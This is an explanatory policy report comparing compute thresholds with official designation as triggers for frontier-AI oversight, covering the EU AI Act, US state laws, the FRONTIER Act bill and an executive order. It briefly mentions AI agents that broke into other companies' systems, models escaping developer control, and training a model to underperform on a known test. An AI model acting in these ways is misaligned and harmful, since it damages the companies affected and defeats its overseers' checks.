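# Fixed thresholds or official designation: how to decide which AI systems get heightened oversight

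## What a trigger for oversight does and the two ways to set one

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence tend to put light duties on many systems and heavy duties on a few. To do that, they need a trigger, which is a test that decides whether a system or its developer falls under heightened oversight. A legislature can set one in two basic ways. It can write a number into the law, such as the amount of computation used to train a system, and apply the heavy duties to everything above it. Or it can have an official body examine systems one at a time and name those it considers dangerous. Real laws combine the two to varying degrees, and people who agree that some AI systems need close oversight still disagree about how to choose them.

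The oversight mostly concerns frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems at or near the limit of what any current system can do. Regulators could require developers to test models for dangerous capabilities, guard them against theft and misuse, open them to outside auditors, and report safety incidents, according to *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024). A regulator can enforce these duties by fining a developer or taking a system off the market. It can also act earlier by requiring a licence or a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough to use. The EU AI Act places its strictest model-level duties on providers of any "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". These providers must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). They must also notify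 the European Commission when they develop such a model, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

Heightened oversight takes a lot of work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, lists what an auditor may need to see: versions of the model with most safeguards removed, the model's internal activations, records of computing use, board minutes, and interviews with staff. A company with thousands of engineers can supply all of this, but a university group that has trained a small translation model cannot, and making it try would have little benefit.

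This leads to the idea of proportionate regulation, in which obligations match the risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes thresholds as the standard tool for it and gives examples from American labour law. Businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue fall below a threshold for record-keeping duties, and firms with at most ten employees are partly exempt from logging workplace injuries. An eleventh employee does not make a workplace dangerous, but the cutoff has to be set somewhere.

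A trigger must also let developers determine whether a duty applies to them before they have to comply, as Schuett and colleagues point out. A duty about handling training data does little good if the developer learns only after release that it applied. Developers can estimate the computation for a training run while they are still budgeting for it, but they can test a model's capabilities only once it exists and observe its effect on the public only once people use it. Officials face the same limit, so they have to rely on a forecast if they want to designate a model before training starts.

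### From bright lines to designation

A bright-line rule is a trigger, usually a number, that lawmakers fix in advance and anyone can apply without judgement. A speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour, for example, means the same thing to the driver and the police officer.

Designation is a decision by an official body that a named system, firm or substance falls under the law. For example, a health ministry designates a new drug when it adds the drug to its list of controlled substances. The drug does not have to cross a numerical threshold first.

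Fixed thresholds and official designation are the ends of a scale. A legislature can make a numerical threshold a rebuttable presumption, so that anyone who crosses it is covered by the law unless they prove they should not be. It can also let officials add systems that fall below the threshold. Or it can give officials a list of factors to weigh instead of a decisive number, such as test results and the number of users. At the far end of the scale, officials choose their own criteria and might not publish them. Schuett and colleagues describe a similar scale for the duties a law imposes, from "AI systems should be safe and secure" to a prescribed testing protocol. They expect the right point on it to vary between requirements and to shift over time. The choice of trigger is separate from the choice of how specific the duties should be, so a law can pair a precise trigger with loosely worded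 duties, or the reverse.

### What each method costs

Legal scholars debated this choice as "rules versus standards" long before AI. A rule's content is set in advance ("no faster than 100 kilometres an hour"), while a standard states an aim ("drive at a reasonable speed") and leaves its content to whoever judges the case afterwards. Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) compares the costs of the two. Rules usually cost more to create, because lawmakers must work out the right answer ahead of time. Standards usually cost more to use, because people trying to comply must predict what an adjudicator will decide, and the adjudicator must work out the answer again for each case. People are also more likely to act on a rule when they can cheaply find out what it requires.

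So the number of cases matters. Suppose a good rule costs €3 million more to write than a standard, and each case under the standard costs the developer and regulator together €100,000 more than under the rule. The rule then pays for itself after 30 cases. Extensive drafting is worth the expense for traffic law, which covers millions of cases, but not for a question that comes up twice in a generation.

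At first, Kaplow's comparison appears to favour designation for frontier AI, because the decisions seem rare. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) said that only a few companies could carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year, which would mean perhaps a dozen decisions a year.

That conclusion is premature, because the dozen leaves out every developer who has to ask a lawyer whether the law applies and learns that it does not. A single case can also cost far more than €100,000 if the official decision rests on serious testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that outside evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks with a model and often get only days, while certification in aviation takes months. Evaluators also use different threat models and scoring rubrics, and often don't state their criteria for passing, which makes their results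 hard to compare. Better judgement would cost more than evaluators now spend. At €2 million a case, the rule in the example pays for itself with the second case. But if the technology changes so fast that lawmakers must rewrite the rule every two years, they pay for the drafting each time, and each version has to save enough to cover its cost within those two years.

Designation also differs a little from Kaplow's standard, which an adjudicator applies to past conduct. An official body can designate a system before any harm occurs, and the developer then knows that the system is subject to heightened oversight. Until then the developer has to guess, but the body can reduce the guesswork by deciding early and giving reasons.

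The comparison rests on assumptions that may not hold for AI. Kaplow treats compliance costs as public information, but an AI developer usually knows far more than the regulator about those costs and about what its models can do, and case-by-case review gives it a reason to slant what it reports. Economic analysis of this kind also assumes that people respond to the law as rational choice theory predicts. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, relaxed that assumption to include findings from behavioural science. Finally, the comparison holds only if the officials who apply a standard share the legislature's goals and have enough staff to find out what those goals are.

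Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, separates how finely a law distinguishes between cases from when somebody supplies that detail. The common description of rules as crude and standards as accurate confuses the two. Lawmakers could write a detailed rule in advance, with one limit for models trained on biological data and another for chatbots, and officials could apply a standard very roughly. A single threshold makes mistakes because it applies one number to every case, regardless of when that number is set.

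### Counting the mistakes and pricing them

A trigger can err in two ways. It can cover systems that are not dangerous (over-inclusion) or miss systems that are (under-inclusion). Some errors of both kinds are unavoidable when the trigger uses a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for the danger itself. Schuett and colleagues call training computation a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are themselves a proxy for risk.

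An invented example shows how the mistakes add up. Of 100 models, 10 are dangerous. A high numerical threshold catches 20 models, including 7 of the dangerous ones. A lower threshold catches 40, including 9 of the dangerous ones. Officials who review all 100 models also catch 9, but wrongly designate 5 harmless models. Needless oversight costs €2 million per harmless model, and each missed dangerous model causes €50 million of expected harm. Checking a model against a threshold costs €10,000, while reviewing it properly costs €1 million. The totals exclude the cost of overseeing dangerous models, since that spending is justified.

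| | High line | Low line | Case-by-case review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless models covered (over-inclusion) | 13 | 31 | 5 |
| Dangerous models missed (under-inclusion) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Total mistakes | 16 | 32 | 6 |
| Cost of over-inclusion | €26 million | €62 million | €10 million |
| Cost of under-inclusion | €150 million | €50 million | €50 million |
| Cost of applying the trigger | €1 million | €1 million | €100 million |
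| Total cost | €177 million | €113 million | €160 million |

The low threshold costs the least overall, even though it leads to the most mistakes and review leads to by far the fewest. Nearly all of the low threshold's mistakes are the kind that costs little, and using it saves €99 million on reviewing.

Small changes in the assumed costs reverse the ranking. If needless oversight costs €5 million per model, perhaps because it delays a release, the low line costs €206 million and review only €175 million. The two break even at about €3.8 million. This suggests that the choice of trigger should depend partly on how severe the duties are, since a low line does little harm if developers who cross it only have to file some documents, but much more if they have to wait for permission to sell. The cost assigned to missing a dangerous model is the hardest figure to defend, but it does not affect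 the choice between the low line and review here, because each misses one such model.

The review column may also overstate how well reviewers would do. If they rush and miss 3 dangerous models, as many as the high line misses, the cost of review rises to €260 million, making it the worst of the three options. The example also assumes that no developer scales down a model to stay under a line and that nobody pressures the officials.

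### How to count training compute

Most numerical thresholds in AI laws are set in training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing regimes of this type and finds that all of them attach duties to training compute and none to the computation a model later uses to answer users. Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. FLOP per second is a different quantity that measures how fast a chip works. The law-journal article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, FLOP per second is the car's speed.

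For many models a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of words in the text it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 operations. Training then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or 4 more operations. The formula applies to dense models, which use every parameter for every token. For a sparse model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, the formula should count only the ones used.

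The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the AI Act, published that July, include an example that matches the formula. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens used 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. The guidelines also allow developers to estimate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the hours the chips ran by the speed at which they worked. In PPC Land's example of this method, 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100 give a total of 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 490 trillion operations a second for each chip.

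A larger dense model might have 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. The formula then gives 6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 10% below the 10²⁵ threshold above which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. After the main run, developers usually fine-tune the model by training it further on smaller sets of examples, and they may also use computation to generate artificial training data. If this additional work adds 20%, the total becomes 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the threshold.

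Whether the 20% counts towards the threshold depends on the counting rules. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute and that published estimates typically cover only the final run of the main training phase. The EU AI Act also counts the later work, including fine-tuning and the generation of artificial data. The same model can therefore be 10% below the threshold in a research database and 8% above it under the Act. A fixed threshold can be applied without judgement only after lawmakers have decided which compute to count. Even then, the regulator depends on the developer's own figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no jurisdiction with an independent technical means of checking them.

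## How AI laws and orders now decide which systems are covered

By December 2026, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois had laws specifying which frontier AI they cover. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would override much of the state legislation. President Trump had also signed Executive Order 14409, under which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, decides which models are covered, based on tests of what they can do. The laws and the bill instead start from a training-compute threshold, but they differ in what other criteria they use, how a developer can become exempt, and who may change the threshold.

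| | What it measures | Who decides | How a developer gets out | Who can move the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP, or a model's capabilities and impact | Developers report themselves; the European Commission can add models | Show that the model does not match the most advanced ones, or ask for reassessment six months after a designation | The Commission, up or down |
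| California, New York and Illinois | Training compute above 10²⁶ operations, plus revenue for the heavier duties | Developers apply the numbers themselves | Fall below the revenue line, which ends only the heavier duties | The state legislature |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Training compute above 10²⁶ operations, plus revenue and AI spending for the heavier duties | Developers apply the numbers themselves | Fall below the money lines, which ends only the heavier duties | A Commerce Department official, upwards only; Congress, up or down |
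| Executive Order 14409 | Hacking and other cyber capabilities, in classified tests | The director of the NSA | No procedure | The director of the NSA |

### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

The AI Act classifies AI systems as "high-risk" based on their use, for example in border control. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, based on characteristics of the model itself. The European Commission treats training compute above 10²³ FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text. This threshold is only a guide, since a model can exceed it but lack the required generality, or qualify without reaching it.

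The stricter category is general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 51*, a model belongs in this category if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission interprets "high impact" as matching or exceeding the most advanced models. Compute is only evidence of such capabilities, which are presumed at 10²⁵ FLOP.

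A model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP could also meet the capability test, and its provider would then be legally required to report it. But the Commission tells providers of models below that level that it does not expect them to notify it unless it has designated their model, so for them the presumption works almost like a fixed threshold.

The European Commission's *Article 52* gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that its model will cross the threshold, even if only slightly, like the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example. The two weeks can start before training does, because the Commission expects providers to estimate their compute before they start a large run.

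The developer can send arguments with the notification, but it must show that its model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risk. It can submit evidence, for example, that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. Pointing to safeguards generally doesn't work, because the European Commission considers that a well-protected model still presents systemic risk, though at an acceptable level. The strict duties apply as soon as the model meets the threshold, so the developer has to comply while it waits for an answer. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end for that model from then on.

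This rebuttal gets easier each year, because the best models keep improving and a model just above 10²⁵ FLOP falls further behind them. But officials have to judge every rebuttal, and there could soon be many. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. If many of their developers contest the classification, the Commission will have to do much of the case-by-case work that a fixed threshold is meant to avoid.

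The Commission also had to define what counts as one model, since developers keep training a model after they release it and often sell the result under a new name. It treats everything a provider develops from the same large pre-training run, the main phase of training, as a single model. A different company that modifies the model usually becomes a provider itself only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so even a release from late 2026 can still be in its grace period if it comes from the same run as one of those models. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether it does, because that can depend on technical details the developer keeps private.

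### Designation below the line

The Commission can add models that developers should have reported but did not. It can also designate a model because of its capabilities or impact, whatever its training compute. It can do this on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, an advisory body of 60 independent experts.

The criteria for designation are in Annex XIII of the Act. The Act's recitals, which Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, a law firm's online copy of the Act, reproduces, give examples:

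- the quality or size of the training data
- the number of business users and end users
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- its autonomy and scalability
- the tools it has access to

The Commission makes an "overall assessment" of these criteria, so no single one has to be decisive. It has said that autonomy and tool use can be the deciding factors for models that run AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. A developer could not predict from this list whether the Commission would designate its model, but the list lets the Commission respond to a small model with a hundred million users, which a compute threshold would miss.

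Providers have a harder time leaving heightened oversight after a designation than after crossing the threshold. A designated provider must wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and it must give objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

The Commission does not appear to have publicly confirmed any designation below 10²⁵ FLOP. The route through the experts is also very new. According to the European Commission's end-of-July press release, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Scientific Panel had only recently held its first meeting.

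Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. No such list seems to be public. Without one, outsiders can only guess which models the strict duties cover. They also can't tell whether any developer has successfully rebutted its model's classification, which would be the most useful evidence of how many harmless models the threshold covers.

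### Attempts to change the EU number

Article 51 directs the Commission to raise or lower the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission would do this through a delegated act, which lets it change non-essential parts of a law without sending the law back through the legislature. The Parliament or the member states can still object. The Commission can update the Annex XIII criteria in the same way.

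Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a threshold meant to catch a fixed level of danger would have to fall. The Act, however, compares each model with the most advanced ones. If the most advanced models use more and more compute, a threshold meant to identify them would have to rise.

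So far, most of the pressure has been to raise the compute threshold. Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, also supported a revision. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal Commission note from February 2026 prioritised reviewing the threshold that year over work on the systemic-risk criteria. Bertuzzi found that two months later the Commission still had not committed to an update.

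In May 2026 the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amended the AI Act but left its compute threshold unchanged. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, explains that the regulation postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The consolidated Act of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, and the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, an undated web page, describes the threshold as "currently under review".

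### The first months of EU enforcement

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, ask for access to a model to test it, require a developer to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal talks with developers as the Commission's preferred first step, before it uses these powers.

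The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their stricter duties, so the classification already determines how closely the AI Office examines a company. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed that this was the first use of the new powers but did not name the companies. The questions covered safety, cybersecurity and copyright.

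The requests came a few weeks after a series of security incidents at large AI developers, some involving AI agents that broke into other companies' systems. In September a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could restrict or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, points out that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that by October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, while lawyers disputed how far the Act reaches. The Commission then asked both companies for more detail, including the number of incidents and where they had affected the EU.

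*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders from signatories including civil-society groups, members of the European Parliament and AI researchers. They object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute use and test results. At present, a developer that underestimates its compute and sends no notification escapes the stricter duties until the Commission finds out and designates the model.

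### The American state laws

The American compute threshold is ten times higher. It goes back at least to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It also let the Commerce Department replace both thresholds.

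California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations. A dense model trained on 15 trillion tokens reaches the EU threshold at about 111 billion parameters and the three states' threshold at about 1.1 trillion.

The state laws also use revenue to separate lighter from heavier duties, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (June 2026). Any developer above the compute line must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. A large frontier developer, which is above a revenue line as well, must also publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. New York's revenue line is $500 million a year, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and California uses the same figure. California's law took effect in January 2026, and the New York and Illinois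 laws take effect at the start of 2027.

A company's revenue is some indication of whether it can afford the paperwork, but a poor indication of whether its model is dangerous. A well-funded laboratory that has trained a model with 10²⁷ operations but sells nothing would have only the lighter duties. However, a company's lawyers can check from its own records whether it meets the compute and revenue thresholds, without asking an official.

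The Future of Privacy Forum mentions no power for officials in any of the three states to cover a model below the compute threshold. It does describe ways to keep the laws current. California requires regular recommendations on whether to update the key definitions, though its legislature would still have to pass any new threshold. New York lets officials write rules to implement its law.

### The FRONTIER Act and its raise-only thresholds

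In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft that left threshold updates to annual recommendations, much like California's law. Their later bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), lets an official change the thresholds, but only in one direction.

The bill defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a broadly trained model that can do many different tasks) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Anyone who has trained or started training such a model is a frontier developer. Two higher tiers depend on money, totaled over the previous 36 months and across affiliated companies.

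| Tier | Gross revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main additional duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish transparency reports and report safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish a risk framework and have an annual compliance audit |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Have a licensed outside organisation assess whether the safeguards are good enough |

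A company must pass both the revenue test and the spending test to enter a tier, so one with $4 billion in revenue and $20 billion in spending would be large but not very large. The spending test ties the law more closely to the scale of a company's AI work. Because the large tier has a low revenue requirement, far fewer well-funded laboratories would escape it than under a $500 million revenue threshold. A company that spends billions before it has any customers would still stay in the bottom tier.

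A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and publish the conclusion with reasons. The Under Secretary could raise the compute or monetary thresholds by regulation, but only Congress could lower them. Any increase would take effect at least 180 days after publication.

The Under Secretary has to aim for thresholds that cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest, taking better algorithms into account, but can only change the thresholds to cover fewer developers. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ after two years, a quarter of the threshold. The Under Secretary could find this in the first review, but Congress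 would have to lower the threshold. This limit protects small developers from an official who wants to regulate more of them.

### Emergency orders

The U.S. House of Representatives bill also allows official judgement about individual models. Under section 8, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also contribute to the risk in one of a few ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

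The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip both steps if the danger is too imminent. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer can request a hearing within the first ten days, and at that hearing the Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.

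A final order needs a written finding with the facts and reasons behind it. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after a new finding. A provisional order followed by a final one could therefore stop a model for up to 135 days based on a single full finding. Each order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets them.

As part of this process, if an outside organisation that assesses very large developers determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

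These orders are a weaker backstop than designation under the EU Act, because the Secretary can use them only against frontier models, which the bill defines by compute. The Secretary could not issue one against a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations. As a partial exception, an order against one model also covers modified versions of it and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs, unless the order provides otherwise. This would stop a developer from using a restricted model to train a smaller replacement.

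The bill, whose text dates from 22 July 2026, is not law, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. The Office of Rep. Trahan says the bill's pre-emption clause, which would block state rules on the same subjects, is aimed at laws like those in California, New York and Illinois. If the bill passed in this form, federal officials could raise the compute threshold, and states could no longer set lower thresholds to cover the systems left out.

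### Classified tests under Executive Order 14409

The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The order, which contains no compute threshold, also requires the process to establish the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting other officials, including the national cyber director and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency.

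The order also sets a threshold, but it is not a bright-line rule because developers cannot look it up and apply it themselves. A developer can ask the government to assess a model that is still under development, and the agencies can share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". These assessments measure a dangerous capability much more directly than compute does. However, they cover only one kind of danger, so a model that was poor at hacking but very good at designing pathogens would not qualify under the order.

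Participation is voluntary. Participating developers can give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that nothing in that section of the order authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release. The category also affects what the government does with a model, because the order directs officials to help agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals and community banks, get access to covered frontier models for defence where appropriate.

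The White House order sets no date for reviewing the threshold and does not require the NSA to publish its designations or the reasons for them. It gives developers no procedure for contesting a designation or having one removed, and no rights they could enforce in court.

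## The case for a fixed number and the case for official judgement

Much of the published argument about compute thresholds dates from 2024. The EU had just adopted its threshold, and California's legislature had passed SB 1047, a bill that put safety duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) describes the debate as whether to set a threshold based on cost and compute or to "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". California still adopted the same compute threshold later, in SB 53.

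Few writers argue purely for a fixed number or purely for official judgement. The main defenders of a compute threshold want to use it only to decide which models get a closer look. One of its best-known critics would replace it with a different formula rather than an official's discretion. The case for official judgement therefore relies partly on arguments by people who were not arguing for it.

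### A cheap first filter

A regulator has to pick out the few models that might cause large-scale harm before anyone knows what those models can do. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that training compute is currently the best measure for this purpose. More compute lowers a model's loss, the error in its predictions. Lower loss tends to bring greater capabilities, and a more capable model can do more damage if it is misused or widely relied on. These links are imperfect, so they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They still defend it because its practical advantages are hard to find in any other measure.

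Compute is a single number that is easy to calculate, and it doesn't go out of date the way a test of capabilities can. Because developers know it in advance, it can trigger duties that apply during training, such as protecting a valuable model from theft. Cloud companies could check the figure from their own records without seeing the model's design or training data, although no government has yet set up such a check.

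A developer also has to give up capability to stay below a compute threshold, because with a given set of training methods, using less compute produces a weaker model. The regulator has less reason to worry about that weaker model. A developer could lower a model's score on a known test while giving up much less capability, by training the model to do badly on that test and nothing else.

Training runs that use more compute also cost more. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a run of 10²⁵ operations would cost about $7 million, and for 10²⁶ about $70 million, excluding staff and earlier experiments. Companies with that much to spend can usually afford to comply, and most university groups never come near the threshold.

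Heim and Koessler argue that compute should serve only as an "initial filter". Crossing the threshold should trigger duties that are fairly cheap and easy to reverse: notifying the regulator, testing the model and assessing its risks. The results should determine which safeguards the developer needs. A regulator could require some precautions in the meantime, such as stronger security, but the developer should be able to drop them if the tests show they are unnecessary. They also argue that most AI rules, including those on copyright and on discrimination in hiring, should not depend on compute.

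*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, on the Institute for Law & AI's website, reaches much the same conclusion and adds an argument about unknown dangers. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Early versions of GPT-3, for example, could barely do arithmetic until performance jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from the way people measure performance. But if they are real, officials who test only for dangers they have thought of could miss a new one, while a compute threshold covers a model simply because its training run was unusually large.

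*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an opinion piece published by the AI news site Transformer the month after Newsom's veto, turns this into a procedure. The regulator sets the threshold just above the compute of models already in use. Developers test everything above it for abilities such as helping to make a bioweapon, and the government restricts a model only if the tests find such abilities. If a whole generation of models proves harmless, the regulator raises the threshold and waits for the next generation. The piece deliberately leaves aside what should happen later, when better algorithms bring the same abilities to models below the raised threshold.

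### What a compute count leaves out

In July 2024, Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, called existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Sara Hooker is a computer scientist who then led the research arm of Cohere, a company that builds language models. Her main objection is that compute measures what goes into a model, and the relationship between that and what the model can do keeps changing. Cleaner training data reduces the compute a developer needs. So does distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. She points out that Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, with 176 billion. (Parameters are only part of the compute formula, so a small model can still use a lot of compute if it learns from enough text.)

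Developers can also improve a model after the main training run by letting it work through a problem in steps, having it produce several answers and keeping the best, or connecting it to a search engine. Hooker and her opponents both cite research that puts the gains from some of these techniques at roughly 5 to 20 times. If a gain of 5 times is equivalent to 5 times as much training compute, a model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of the EU threshold, could perform like one trained at the threshold.

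Heim and Koessler reply that these techniques also improve large models, and that some work better on them, so the models with the most compute would still tend to be the most capable. They suggest setting the threshold according to what models can do after such improvements, perhaps with a roughly tenfold margin for future techniques. They also expect better algorithms to weaken the threshold gradually, which would leave regulators time to adjust it.

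Transformer addressed a more specific challenge, because OpenAI had just released o1, a model that relies heavily on reasoning at length before it answers. The piece suggests counting the compute used for reinforcement learning or even for answering users. A law could also cover any model with capabilities similar to those of models above the threshold, which the piece calls "a bit of a fudge". This would lose part of the argument for a fixed number, since somebody would have to judge which capabilities are similar.

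The objection was still common in 2026, when *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* described falling compute needs as the most widely discussed structural threat to this kind of regulation. Hooker's complaint that the thresholds covered almost no model in use is weaker now that developers have trained many models above the EU's threshold.

Keeping the number current takes time. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* warns that legal definitions for other new technologies became useless or even counterproductive when regulators failed to update them quickly. It suggests that Congress could let an agency change the number first and take public comments afterwards. An official with the power to designate systems could respond to a surprising model without changing a rule.

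### Small models and risky uses

Newsom's veto message warned that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than those the bill covered. The law-journal article gives an example from drug discovery. Researchers set MegaSyn, a program for designing molecules, to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known agents and new compounds predicted to be at least as deadly.

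Defenders of a fixed number have no full answer on specialised models. One option is a lower threshold for biology, like the 10²³ operations in President Biden's executive order. Hooker found that this threshold could both catch models that seemed no more dangerous and be easily avoided. By mid-2024 one biological model had already exceeded it by a factor of six without appearing any more dangerous than earlier ones. And because it applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological data, a developer could escape it by keeping such data below half of the total. Heim and Koessler are themselves unsure whether compute thresholds make sense in biology. The law-journal article concedes that in some fields dangerous models may need so little compute that no threshold would be practical.

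Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) disputes the link between capability and risk. It compares assessing a model by its compute to assessing the danger of electricity by its wattage, when the same wattage could go to a refrigerator or a dangling live wire. A language model that searches a historical archive can do little harm, but a similar model that summarises hospital patients' notes could do a lot. Safety training also changes a model's risk, but the compute figure doesn't reflect this. The primer relies heavily on Hooker's essay, so the two are not independent, and Cohere, as a developer, has a stake in which models the rules cover.

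Heim and Koessler accept most of this but conclude that if the danger comes from using a model in a hospital, the law should regulate that use, as the AI Act does with its separate high-risk category. Transformer similarly says that other rules should deal with problems such as racial bias. The compute threshold then only has to identify general-purpose models that could be dangerous wherever people use them.

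Hooker also objects that no government has explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. A number that is too low overloads the regulator, and one that is too high becomes what she calls "decorative". She would rank each year's models on an index of several measures and examine roughly the top 5 to 10%. The cutoff would move automatically as models improved, much as the EU's poverty line moves with incomes. Cohere would rely more on judgement, and suggests that regulators also assess possible harms qualitatively and consider how many people a model affects.

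However, a moving cutoff makes it harder for developers to predict which models will get heightened oversight. A developer can calculate its own compute, but it can't know before training how its model will rank against everything its competitors release that year.

### Judging a model by what it can do

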